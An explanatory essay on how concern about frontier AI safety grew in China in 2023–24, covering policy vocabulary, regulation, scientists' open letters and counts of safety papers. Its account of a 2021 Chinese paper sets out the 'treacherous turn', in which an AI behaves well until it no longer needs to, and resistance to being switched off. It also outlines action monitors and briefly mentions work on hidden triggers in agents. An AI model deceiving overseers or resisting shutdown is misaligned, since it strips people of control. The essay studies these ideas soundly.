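# How concern about frontier AI safety grew in China, 2023 to 2024

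## What "AI safety" means in Chinese, and what policy was about before 2023

Frontier AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI systems. People might misuse such systems on a large scale, for instance to make biological weapons, or might lose the ability to direct, correct or stop them. Until the end of 2022, these dangers were marginal in Chinese debate about AI. By the summer of 2024, some of China's best-known computer scientists had signed warnings together with foreign colleagues, the start-up Zhipu AI had joined an international safety pledge, and the Communist Party's leaders had called for oversight of AI safety in the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead. Matt Sheehan, a Chinese AI policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, wrote in *China's Views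 on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) that for most of the previous five years it was unclear whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the worry about extreme risks. By August 2024, he saw "mounting evidence" that they did.

Anyone who wants to date this change, or judge how deep it went, has to deal with a problem of vocabulary first.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Translators have therefore had to choose how to render it in a formula that Chinese leaders have used for years to describe what AI should be: *anquan*, *kekao*, *kekong* (安全、可靠、可控). The other two words mean "reliable" and "controllable". DigiChina, a project that puts Chinese technology policy into English, used "safe" in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the government's AI plan. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of a report on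 a speech by Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, has "secure", and DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of an expert group's governance principles has "safe/secure". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used "safety" for another Xi speech, in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Someone reading only the English might conclude that Xi worried about hostile foreigners in 2018 and faulty machines in 2025, although the Chinese wording was the same both times.

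Some analysts, including Sheehan, write "safety/security" when the context doesn't make clear which is meant. The reader still has to work out which of at least four dangers a Chinese speaker has in mind.

Content security means preventing the spread of text, images or video that the state considers illegal or politically harmful. This sense is still current. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes standards, released in March 2025 in the name of AI safety, that list 31 main risks for developers to guard against, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top.

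Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that promotes AI safety, distinguishes AI safety from AI security in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). In its definition, AI safety protects against broadly harmful consequences such as accidents and misuse, while AI security keeps attackers from compromising the system, its data or the buildings that house it. The two overlap, since using a model to mount a cyberattack or design a pathogen is both a safety and a security problem.

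National control over technology depends on who owns and supplies the parts. When Xi told the Politburo in 2018 that core AI technologies must be "firmly grasped in our own hands", he was concerned about dependence on foreign technology. "Controllable" in this sense means controllable by China, so a model that always followed instructions but ran on American chips would not count as controllable.

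Frontier AI safety, as Concordia AI uses the term, covers both the most capable general-purpose models and narrow systems in dangerous fields, such as bioengineering models. It leaves out autonomous weapons to concentrate on non-military risks.

One text can mix several of these meanings. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a draft Chinese national standard, covers some cybersecurity concerns but deals mainly with content the party objects to, from pornography to criticism of its monopoly on power, according to the translators' note in CSET's English version. The word *anquan* in a policy document therefore proves very little about the policy's purpose, which is better judged by the harm the drafters name and what they require anyone to do about it. By that measure, Chinese AI policy before 2023 was first about growth and then about information.

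### Catching up: the 2017 plan

The State Council, roughly China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. It is mostly a plan for industry. It called for China to draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading position in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to be worth more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. The plan acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips and major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, and had far too few top researchers.

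The plan also lists possible damage to employment, privacy, law, social stability and international relations, and calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. Near the end, one of six supporting measures is a system for supervising and evaluating AI security. This measure calls for research on AI's effects on national security and state secrets, an early-warning mechanism and stronger cybersecurity. It also asks officials to watch employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term. By 2025, China was to have some capacity to assess and control AI security. The closest the plan comes to a fear of runaway machines is a passing reference to "robot alienation" in a list of problems for international study.

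Singer and Sheehan (2025) point out in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese leaders of the time understood AI through particular uses, such as face recognition, speech recognition and factory automation. Policymakers could not yet see what general-purpose generative models would do, but they could see an investment race that China seemed able to win. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity funding for AI rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, when American start-ups received 38 percent. The Ministry of Science and Technology ran the effort, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, played only a marginal part.

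Xi's speech to the Politburo, the party's top leadership group, on 31 October 2018 had the same balance. Most of it concerned research, industry, talent and better public services. Xi used the formula late in the speech, in a sentence where he also asked officials to analyse potential risks and safeguard "the interests of the people and national security". Sheehan thinks that when leaders used the formula in these years, they meant national security and sovereign control of AI more than the technical safety of the systems. The rest of the speech supports his reading. But because the formula is vague enough to cover almost any later worry, and Xi was still using it in April 2025, its continued use cannot show when anyone started to worry about frontier AI.

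### Controlling content: the rules on algorithms and deepfakes

According to Singer and Sheehan, from early 2020 many in the party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI, and the economy looked strong enough to withstand a crackdown on technology companies. Binding rules followed this change of mood, and the CAC took the lead. Its first two AI regulations covered software that selects what people see online and software that generates synthetic content.

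The CAC and three other government bodies issued the regulation on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2022), Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy". Article 24 requires any provider whose service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" to file details of its algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. Article 27 also requires a security assessment for these providers. A company that fails to file and then refuses to correct the failure can be fined up to 100,000 yuan.

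The regulation on "deep synthesis", the official term for AI-made or AI-altered text, sound and images, followed in November 2022. Article 4 requires providers to keep to "the correct political direction" (AGORA's translation, *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022). Providers must also label material that could mislead the public. Article 15 requires a security assessment for tools that edit faces or voices, and for tools that generate other things that might involve national security or the nation's image. Article 20 requires one for new products that could sway or mobilise the public.

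A service had to go through one of these assessments if it could influence public opinion, forge a face or embarrass the state. Under these articles, the requirement did not depend on how capable a model was or whether its operators could stop it. A popular news feed plainly had to be assessed, but a system that helped a few laboratories design dangerous molecules would have had no obvious reason to be. The phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation goes back to 2018 rules on internet services. DigiChina's *Translation* of those rules notes, in its editors' comments, that the government's idea of cybersecurity included the danger of destabilised public opinion.

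Besides censorship, the early rules covered the treatment of users and workers. Providers of recommendation algorithms must let users switch personalisation off, may not charge unreasonably different prices based on customers' habits, and must protect the pay and rest of workers whose jobs an app assigns. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) ranks information control as the overriding goal of the early rules, followed by a real effort to deal with AI's social and economic effects, and then leadership in AI. He considers being first in the world to regulate a "nice-to-have".

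*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) concludes that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far and is likely to remain so. The paper also describes newer attention to weapons and loss of control, but this came in a non-binding framework. ChatGPT disrupted the timetable for regulation but not these priorities. OpenAI released it five days after the CAC had finished the deep synthesis regulation, and by April 2023 the CAC had drafted another set of rules for generative AI.

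### The 2021 Ethical Norms

One document from this period does use the language of loss of control. On 25 September 2021, an expert committee attached to the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by the Tsinghua University technology policy scholar Xue Lan, published its Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. One of its six basic norms, on controllability and trustworthiness, calls for people to have the right to shut down an AI system at any time. The norm ends with the instruction to "ensure that AI is always under human control", in CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021).

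Sheehan calls this the first hint that worries specific to frontier AI were entering policy discussion. "Hint" is about right, because the norms were soft law. CSET notes that the committee gave no means of enforcing them and no punishment for ignoring them. They came from advisers to a single ministry, which was losing influence, since it signed neither of the CAC's regulations. The leadership did not adopt the wording until October 2023, when Xi used nearly the same words in a diplomatic initiative.

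The wording is also less clear than it looks in hindsight. The committee reported that it had weighed public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. The line on human control comes directly after the rights to refuse an AI service and to withdraw from one. Somebody thinking mainly about pushy apps and automated decisions could have written all of it. Some members of the committee quite possibly had more drastic scenarios in mind, but the text does not show whether they did.

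Ethics rules with procedures behind them came years later. China released the final trial version of a regulation on AI ethics reviews in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*. The earlier draft provided for review committees and follow-up checks on approved work, generally at least once a year.

### How expert advice reaches policy

Chinese professors supply much of the material from which ministries make rules, so their views matter even though a committee of them could not speak for the leadership. Sheehan describes the process as a funnel with four layers: real-world events, the outlook of Xi and the party, a "world of ideas" in which scholars, journalists and companies argue, and the bureaucracy that writes the rules. Ideas move back and forth between the layers.

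The recommendation rules, for example, began with a concern about news. In 2017 an algorithm chose what users saw on ByteDance's news apps, and the party considered this a threat to its power to set the public agenda. While officials and scholars discussed remedies, academics and journalists documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms imposed on food delivery riders, and the regulation came to include protections for workers. The CAC wrote the draft, then brought in other ministries as co-signatories to secure their support. Companies also influenced the deepfake rules. Tencent popularised the bland term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) lists "corporate thought leadership" beside face-swap apps and investigative journalism among the influences on governance.

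Xi set the overall direction. He has intervened in the details of other policies, but as of mid-2023 Sheehan found no sign that he had done so for AI regulation. A general phrase from Xi, such as the three-part formula, gives everyone below him a goal but leaves them to argue over what it means. Ministries argue because they compete for influence and each wants its own policies adopted higher up. Nobody proposes what Xi has ruled out, and there is hardly any debate on the most sensitive subjects, but AI was new and technical enough to leave more room for debate than usual.

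Scientists also have direct access to China's top leaders. The Politburo holds study sessions at which an invited expert lectures and Xi then speaks. Gao Wen of Peking University gave the lecture at the 2018 session on AI. He also sat on the advisory committee for the 2017 plan, and in 2021 he co-wrote a paper on the catastrophic potential of artificial general intelligence. The legislature's Standing Committee hears lectures as well. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* covers one on AI's development and social impact by Tan, a computer vision professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This access doesn't necessarily give scientists influence, because study sessions also serve to signal priorities to lower officials and improve the leaders' image, as the scholar Yiyi Lu noted in a passage that DigiChina quotes. Gao's lecture doesn't show that the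 Politburo shared his views, and he gave it three years before he published the paper.

In the United States, company executives often dominate public debate about AI policy. Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate, according to Sheehan, and academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies. Chinese companies do lobby, but quietly, as Baidu did when it pushed for softer generative AI rules in 2023. A change of mind among a few dozen senior scientists could therefore matter more in Beijing than in Washington, as long as it did not conflict with what the party already wanted.

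### The main institutions

- The CAC regulates the internet, data and AI, and its first concern is online content.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy after 2017 and sponsored the early ethics documents.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology co-signed both of the CAC's first AI regulations and supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank whose experts have worked closely with the CAC.
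- The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, gained weight in AI policy from 2023, when growth became more urgent, as Singer and Sheehan recount.
- TC260 is the standards committee under the CAC that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. Sheehan and Singer call it the country's most influential AI standards body.
- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Shanghai AI Lab are state-backed laboratories. Both belong to the founding members that *AI Safety in China #19*, an issue of a specialist newsletter, lists for the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).
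- CnAISDA itself dates only from February 2025. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up to study advanced AI.

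## How scientists' warnings became a public debate after ChatGPT

The Carnegie Endowment traces Chinese scientists' concern about losing control of AI to a small group in the late 2010s. For years the concern stayed within that group. Until 2023, neither the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai each July, nor the annual BAAI conference in Beijing had a session dedicated to the subject. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By mid-June 2023, Chinese researchers had signed two international open letters about the dangers of advanced AI, and BAAI had devoted a full day of its conference to the subject.

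### Before ChatGPT

In January 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University who later led BAAI, published an article in the newspaper *China Reading Weekly* on whether humans could build a "super brain". According to Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to copying the workings of the human brain in hardware or simulation. He argued that the copy could then overtake the original, because electronic parts outperform neurons and machines can run without rest, work together in any number and repeatedly improve themselves. He thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

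This was an early Chinese discussion of superintelligence, but it was hardly a warning. Huang hoped the super brain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people are, and that humanity would merge into its evolution. He admitted that he might be too optimistic and that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, was more pessimistic that year. He expected AI to move very quickly from human level to superintelligence. He said that if people were going to lose control, they would start to lose it when AI reached human level and would have none left after that.

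In 2018, Huang, who went on to issue frequent warnings about AI, still favored building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a single system able to handle all kinds of intellectual work. Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, had written in the magazine of the China Computer Federation that mainstream researchers were not trying to build AGI and, given the worries about it, should not actively try. Huang replied in the next issue that humanity could not settle for weak AI and that nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence.

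More academics took up the subject after OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2020. In *人工智能风险研究*, published that August, Wang Yanyu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science called for a new research field devoted to AI risk (Wang, 2020). He regarded strong AI as the major danger of the future. He doubted that existing safeguards would contain it, because ethical rules would have no binding force, companies would not police themselves and no area of innovation was off limits.

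Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, was worried about the more immediate harms of biased algorithms and deepfake fraud. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines came close to human intelligence, but "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks that nobody could properly explain or steer. At the time, he dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons. Logogram notes that Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has some incentive to stress the problem.

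### The 2021 paper by Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and colleagues

The most detailed early Chinese account of how AI might escape control was *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence"; Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The seven-person team that wrote it included Huang as well as Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. The Chinese Academy of Engineering funded this warning about superintelligence through a project on both the safety/security of AI and China's independent control of the technology.

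The team named three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine consciousness that nobody can control. The first two apply to AI of any kind. The argument about catastrophe rests on the third, and it goes roughly like this:

1. People design the first version of an AGI, and they can control it well.
2. The AGI can then design its own rules of evolution, possibly far more efficiently than people could. Each improved version is better at making further improvements, until the system is well beyond human understanding.
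3. Weak AI that people can control is nothing to fear. Once an AI surpasses people in every ability and is conscious, however, it becomes hard to judge whether it will go on obeying them.
4. Early testing can't settle the matter. The relationship resembles one between an employer and an agent, except that this agent can work out strategies of its own, so good behaviour in the laboratory is weak evidence of good behaviour later.
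5. If AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, the default result is catastrophe.

Much of this comes from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Liu and colleagues cite it for the "treacherous turn", the moment when a system that has behaved well stops doing so because it no longer needs to. Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* is their source for the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of computer ability as a rising sea that floods a landscape of human skills. The critical point comes when the water reaches the skill of designing AI. They also cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that many Western researchers treat as a founding text.

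The team left out the part of Bostrom's case that gives the last step most of its support. Bostrom argues that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that nearly every goal gives it a reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Without those two claims, the third step shows only that nobody can be sure an AGI will obey. Catastrophe "by default" is a much stronger conclusion, and the team gives no separate argument for it.

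The team wanted scientists to act while AGI was still a research project, by making models interpretable, standardising their design and training, and restricting what they can do. Because nobody can read an AI's values from its code, the team also proposed attaching explicit rules to each action. A separate monitor would watch the sequence of actions and interrupt the system if it departed from acceptable values.

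People would also have to choose an AGI's motives in advance. The team listed four methods, all from Bostrom. Designers could write the rules or goals directly, give the system the goal of limiting itself, start with an agent whose motives are already good and make it more intelligent, or specify a procedure by which the AI works out its own standards. The team saw problems with these methods. For example, an AI told to make people smile might stimulate their facial muscles. They also discussed giving the machine human values through learning, and called for international cooperation and more trained specialists. They wanted a "controlled intelligence explosion" with the right starting conditions and did not propose a halt.

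Parts of the paper are muddled. Logogram calls it "rather meandering" and points out that it treats evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to instil values, then almost immediately says that reproducing the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult. The team also recommended research to help AI develop a humanlike consciousness, just after naming autonomous consciousness as a main source of danger. The paper doesn't get very far as a research plan and is more useful as evidence of what senior Chinese scientists had read and were willing to put their names to two years before the subject became fashionable. They complained that Chinese academics and companies concentrated on developing AI and paid little attention to making AGI safe.

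### The two open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Huang signed it. Anyone can add a name to an online letter, but Huang's signature is safe to accept. According to Logogram, he said in a mid-2025 interview that the letter was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. He would be unlikely to say this about a letter he had not signed, although the claim itself is implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

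For *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*, the South China Morning Post spoke to other signatories in mainland China and Hong Kong, whose reasons varied widely. One signatory, named Cai, shared the fear of the letter's organisers. He thought that people had only "a couple of years" and could not simply pray that a smarter AI would feel compassion for them. He proposed that people evolve alongside AI in the metaverse and "coach it to be good".

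Another signatory, Zhang, wanted large companies to coordinate their development of language models, worried about jobs and disagreed with parts of the letter. Zhao, of the company Tricorder, disliked the trend of using ChatGPT to grade research papers. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean of engineering at the University of Hong Kong, talked mostly about homework and assessment, and said his university would ask students not to use ChatGPT for a semester. Zhao, Ngan and Chen Yongli, who founded the start-up Edgenesis, all said that nobody should take ChatGPT's power lightly. Because several of the signatories were reacting to a chatbot that had just arrived in their workplaces, counting every signature as a sign of concern about loss of control would overstate that concern.

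In May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published the second letter, which is harder to misread. Its single sentence ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* records that the signatories included Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of the seven experts on the government committee behind the 2021 Ethical Norms.

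Before the letters appeared, Zeng and Sun (2023) had surveyed opinion in China on the question in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. In July, Zeng gave his own view at the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI. He said that AI carried "a risk of causing human extinction", and that if people built something much more advanced, "we have not given super-intelligence any practical reasons why it should protect humankind". He added that finding a solution might take decades. He wanted the Council to set up a working group on near-term and long-term dangers, and wanted humans to keep the final decision over nuclear weapons.

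In the same speech, Zeng doubted that generative AI was really intelligent, because he thought it lacked understanding. His fear of extinction therefore did not depend on being impressed by ChatGPT. The chatbot seems to have drawn attention to his warning more than it shaped his reasons for it.

### The forums of May and June

The audience for these warnings grew quickly. On 26 May, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, spoke at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing to which Xi Jinping had sent a congratulatory letter. Most of the speech was about the benefits of large models, but Li also called for preventing a loss of control over advanced AI. Concordia AI knew of no head of a major Chinese technology company who had publicly mentioned the subject before.

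Two weeks later, on 10 June, the BAAI conference held a full day of talks on AI safety and alignment, the work of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) describes it as the conference's first full day on the risks of AGI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked China to help reduce the risks and Chinese alignment researchers to contribute. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained why he now expected superintelligence sooner than he once had. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, discussed with Stuart Russell of Berkeley how AI decisions could reflect everyone's interests and how countries could cooperate before a race to AGI began. Huang spoke about the difficulty of controlling something more intelligent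 than people, and argued that too little was known about building safe AI to declare the discussion closed.

Concordia AI, which advocates for AI safety, co-hosted and moderated the day, and many of the best-known speakers were foreign. The event is therefore poor evidence that Chinese researchers in general had changed their minds. But BAAI is state-backed, and it gave AI safety a day of its main annual event for the first time, which suggests that its leaders considered the subject neither foolish nor politically risky.

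### What the scientists asked for

Several senior figures who agreed that there was a danger began to debate how much money and staff to devote to safety. In November 2023 Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu executive who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua, proposed that 10 percent of capital should go to safety. Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China, who had launched an AI start-up that July, suggested that at least one-fifth of researchers should work on it. Also in November, Yao and Xue Lan, the chair of the Ethical Norms committee, joined an international call for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety.

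At a panel in Beijing in March 2024, Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, explained where his own number came from. He had been surprised to hear at a private meeting that 95 percent of research spending on nuclear power plant equipment goes to safety. He asked whether, if that was true, AI shouldn't spend 10 or 15 percent, since it "may also lead to human extinction" (translated in Bit Wise, 2024, *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*). The comparison is loose, because engineers know in some detail how a reactor fails and nobody knows that about superintelligence. None of these figures came from an estimate of what safety work would cost. The people who proposed them were arguing that current spending was far too low, and the researchers doing the work agreed. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who studies how to interpret AI models, told Sixth Tone that awareness among Chinese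 AI researchers had risen "noticeably" in a year. He still spent less than 30 percent of his time on safety, partly because he couldn't get enough funding.

Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin made their fullest case in work with foreign colleagues. With Russell and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, they convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In May 2024, Yao, Zhang and Xue joined Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) in publishing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal *Science*. They wrote that companies were turning to general-purpose systems that can act and pursue goals on their own, and that greater capability and autonomy could soon multiply AI's effects. These could include large-scale social harm, malicious use and "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Unlike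 the argument in the 2021 paper, this one does not require an AI to be conscious, only to be capable and to act on goals that its makers did not intend.

At WAIC in July 2024, Yao proposed that researchers pursue "provably safe AGI", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). The phrase implies a system whose safety follows from a mathematical proof, whereas today's developers rely on testing. The goal is natural for a theoretical computer scientist but very demanding, since nobody in 2024 had such a proof for a large language model.

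Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, asked for something more modest at the same conference. He wanted safety to improve as fast as capability, a principle he calls the "AI-45° Law" because progress on a chart of safety against capability should follow a 45-degree line. Zhou thinks the actual line is much too flat because far more work goes into capability. However, neither axis has an agreed unit, and the angle of a line depends on the units. The law therefore works as a statement of priorities, but a regulator could not use it to decide whether a particular model was safe enough to release.

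Zhou and his colleagues later added a three-level plan. The first level uses ordinary training to make a model behave roughly as intended. The second adds methods for inspecting the model and intervening in it. At the third, the model reflects on its own actions and refines its understanding of human values. Logogram objects that some entries on the list, such as ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, are research goals and not yet usable tools. Even so, Zhou's laboratory is among the most active in China on AI safety and has done much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities.

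By contrast, BAAI has not produced much safety research, although Huang has talked about the risks for longer and has called for as much investment in responding to them as in development. In 2025 he said that the right response to a sharp spear was to build a stronger shield and leave the spear alone. This is hard to reconcile with the pause he had supported two years earlier, although he has never withdrawn that support.

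Huang, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo have made most of their statements on the subject in Chinese, to Chinese audiences. Logogram takes this as a reason to doubt that they were mainly performing for foreigners, but allows that some experts may speak up to look farsighted.

### Counting conference sessions

Individual speeches can mislead, because a reader looking for worried scientists will find some, so Concordia AI also counted sessions at three conferences that central government ministries help organise. It classed a session, or "forum", as about safety or governance if its title contained words such as "safety", "governance", "law", "trustworthy" or "ethics".

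| Conference | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| WAIC | 10 of 133 AI forums (7.5%) | 15 of 107 (14%) |
| World Internet Conference | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Zhongguancun Forum | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 |

The share at WAIC nearly doubled, partly because the conference shrank. If WAIC had held 133 forums again in 2024, fifteen of them would have made up 11.3 percent. About 3.8 of the 6.5 percentage points of growth therefore came from the five extra forums, and 2.7 came from the smaller total. The figures for the World Internet Conference are too small to mean much.

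A count of titles also leaves out what people say on stage. The Zhongguancun Forum scores zero for 2023, although Robin Li warned there that year about losing control of AI. It scores zero again for 2024, although Sun Maosong of Tsinghua called there for better data for testing the safety/security of large models. The count could also be too high, since the WAIC total could include a session on AI and copyright law, or one on *anquan* in the sense of censoring chatbots. Concordia AI itself ran one of the fifteen WAIC forums.

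The numbers are better evidence about the organisers than about scientists' beliefs. In 2024 the government upgraded WAIC to a "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance", so an increase in sessions with "governance" in the title was likely whatever researchers thought. Four central ministries and agencies, including the CAC, co-organise the event. The numbers do show that these bodies were content for the subject to take up more of the programme, and a scientist who wanted to raise extreme risks in public could reasonably conclude that this was safe.

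Chinese academics still discuss superintelligence and disagree about what kind of problem it is. *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025) describes philosophers, social scientists and natural scientists as each having their own concept of the danger. Yang Qingfeng, of Fudan University in Shanghai, also reports that Bengio's proposed remedy, a "scientist AI", often strikes people as too idealistic. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a report on superintelligence prepared for a forum at WAIC in July 2026.

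Other scientists have turned to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) carries an interview with Wu Hequan about the risks of these agents. Wu is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which funded the 2021 paper. Unlike Gao, Huang and their colleagues, who had been writing about a machine that did not exist, he was talking about products that people already use.

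## How much technical safety research grew, and how it was counted

Technical papers are better evidence than open-letter signatures of how many Chinese researchers took up AI safety after ChatGPT, because a paper takes months of work and signing a letter takes a minute. Concordia AI, which both promotes and chronicles the field, keeps a database of these papers that begins in April 2023. By its count, output rose from about 6 papers a month in mid-2023 to about 18 a month in 2024, and reached 57 in April 2026. The growth looks real, but its significance depends on which papers Concordia AI chose to count.

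### What gets into the database

A paper qualifies if it has substantial contributions from Chinese authors, is relevant to safety, and studies what Concordia AI considers a frontier model. Frontier models here are mainly large models like those behind chatbots, but also include AI models for scientific research. Preprints, which authors post before a journal or conference accepts them, also count.

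*The State of AI Safety in China* uses "frontier" broadly, counting GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier models but not GPT-3. GPT-3.5 was already behind OpenAI's best model when the database began, so the label covers most work on chatbots of the ChatGPT generation or later.

Concordia AI left out research on smaller models to keep the data clearly defined, and acknowledges that this excludes many papers relevant to safety. The total therefore undercounts Chinese safety research. The rule may also exaggerate the growth. If a professor had spent years studying attacks on small image classifiers and switched to chatbots in 2023, the chatbot papers would appear in the database as new safety research.

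Concordia AI sorts the papers into categories adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher:

| Category | What it covers | Example from a Chinese group |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions benefit society | Making a model "unlearn" specific material |
| Robustness | Resistance to outside interference | Planting hidden triggers in AI agents |
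| Systemic safety | Wider risks, such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes | Watermarks for AI-written text |
| Monitoring: evaluations | Detecting hazardous abilities as they emerge | Test questions on chemical and biological harm |
| Monitoring: interpretability | Explaining what happens inside a model | Reading a model's "beliefs" from its internal activity |
| Monitoring: other | Further checks, such as finding trojans | |

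Alignment is the most popular category and the most loosely defined. The usual methods train a model to give answers that people prefer, and they work whether the unwanted answer is instructions for making nerve gas or a joke about the Communist Party. FLAMES, a test from Shanghai AI Lab, covers both standard principles of harmlessness and Chinese values such as harmony. A paper can therefore count as frontier AI safety research even if its authors were not worried about losing control of AI.

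### Reconciling the paper counts

Concordia AI's early figures seem to disagree. In May 2024, *The State of AI Safety in China* reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the latest six months, up from 6 a month over the previous seven. Concordia AI's review of 2024 gave averages of about 7 a month for 2023 and 18 for 2024. These periods overlap, so the figures can be used to estimate roughly how the monthly count changed in between.

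| Period | Papers per month | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| April to October 2023 | 6 | about 42 |
| November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 | just under 90 |
| April to December 2023 | about 7 | about 63 |
| January to mid-December 2024 | 18 | about 207 |

If 63 papers came out between April and December 2023, 42 of them by the end of October, then about 21 came out in November and December, or 10 or 11 a month. Subtracting those 21 from the total of just under 90 for November to April leaves a little under 70 for the first four months of 2024. That is about 17 a month, almost the same as the average for all of 2024.

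So the figures are consistent, and they suggest that most of the increase came in about half a year, between the autumn of 2023 and the start of 2024. The apparent rise from "nearly 15" to 18 is mostly an effect of averaging, because the lower figure includes two slower months. The calculation uses rounded numbers, so the real rate for November and December could have been from about 7 to 14 papers a month. It also assumes that Concordia AI averaged 2023 over the nine months it covered and didn't later add many papers to the early months.

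Many of the papers that appeared around the turn of the year probably began in the middle of 2023, when the open letters and the BAAI conference were drawing attention to safety. But ChatGPT had also given the field a new kind of model to study, and research on large models was growing generally. The counts don't show how much of the increase came from interest in safety rather than in chatbots, or whether safety's share of Chinese AI research rose.

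### Why the number of groups doubled

Concordia AI calls a team a "key group" if at least one of its researchers was an "anchor author" of three or more qualifying papers. Anchor authors are the last two or three people named on a paper, who are likely to have guided the work.

An earlier list, from October 2023, had 13 groups under a much looser rule. For the May 2024 report, Concordia AI dropped five that had published too little relevant work, merged two at Tsinghua that had the same leader, and added four new ones, which left 11. By December 2024 there were 24.

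Concordia AI suggests that this doubling, while the number of papers held steady, could mean that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus. That may be true, but the total also depends heavily on the length of the period counted. The May count covered about 13 months of papers, and by December the database covered more than 20. If Concordia AI counted everyone's papers from April 2023 onwards, the total would have risen even if researchers' publishing habits had not changed. For example, a professor who published one qualifying paper every June and every November would have had two by May 2024, too few to count, and four by mid-December.

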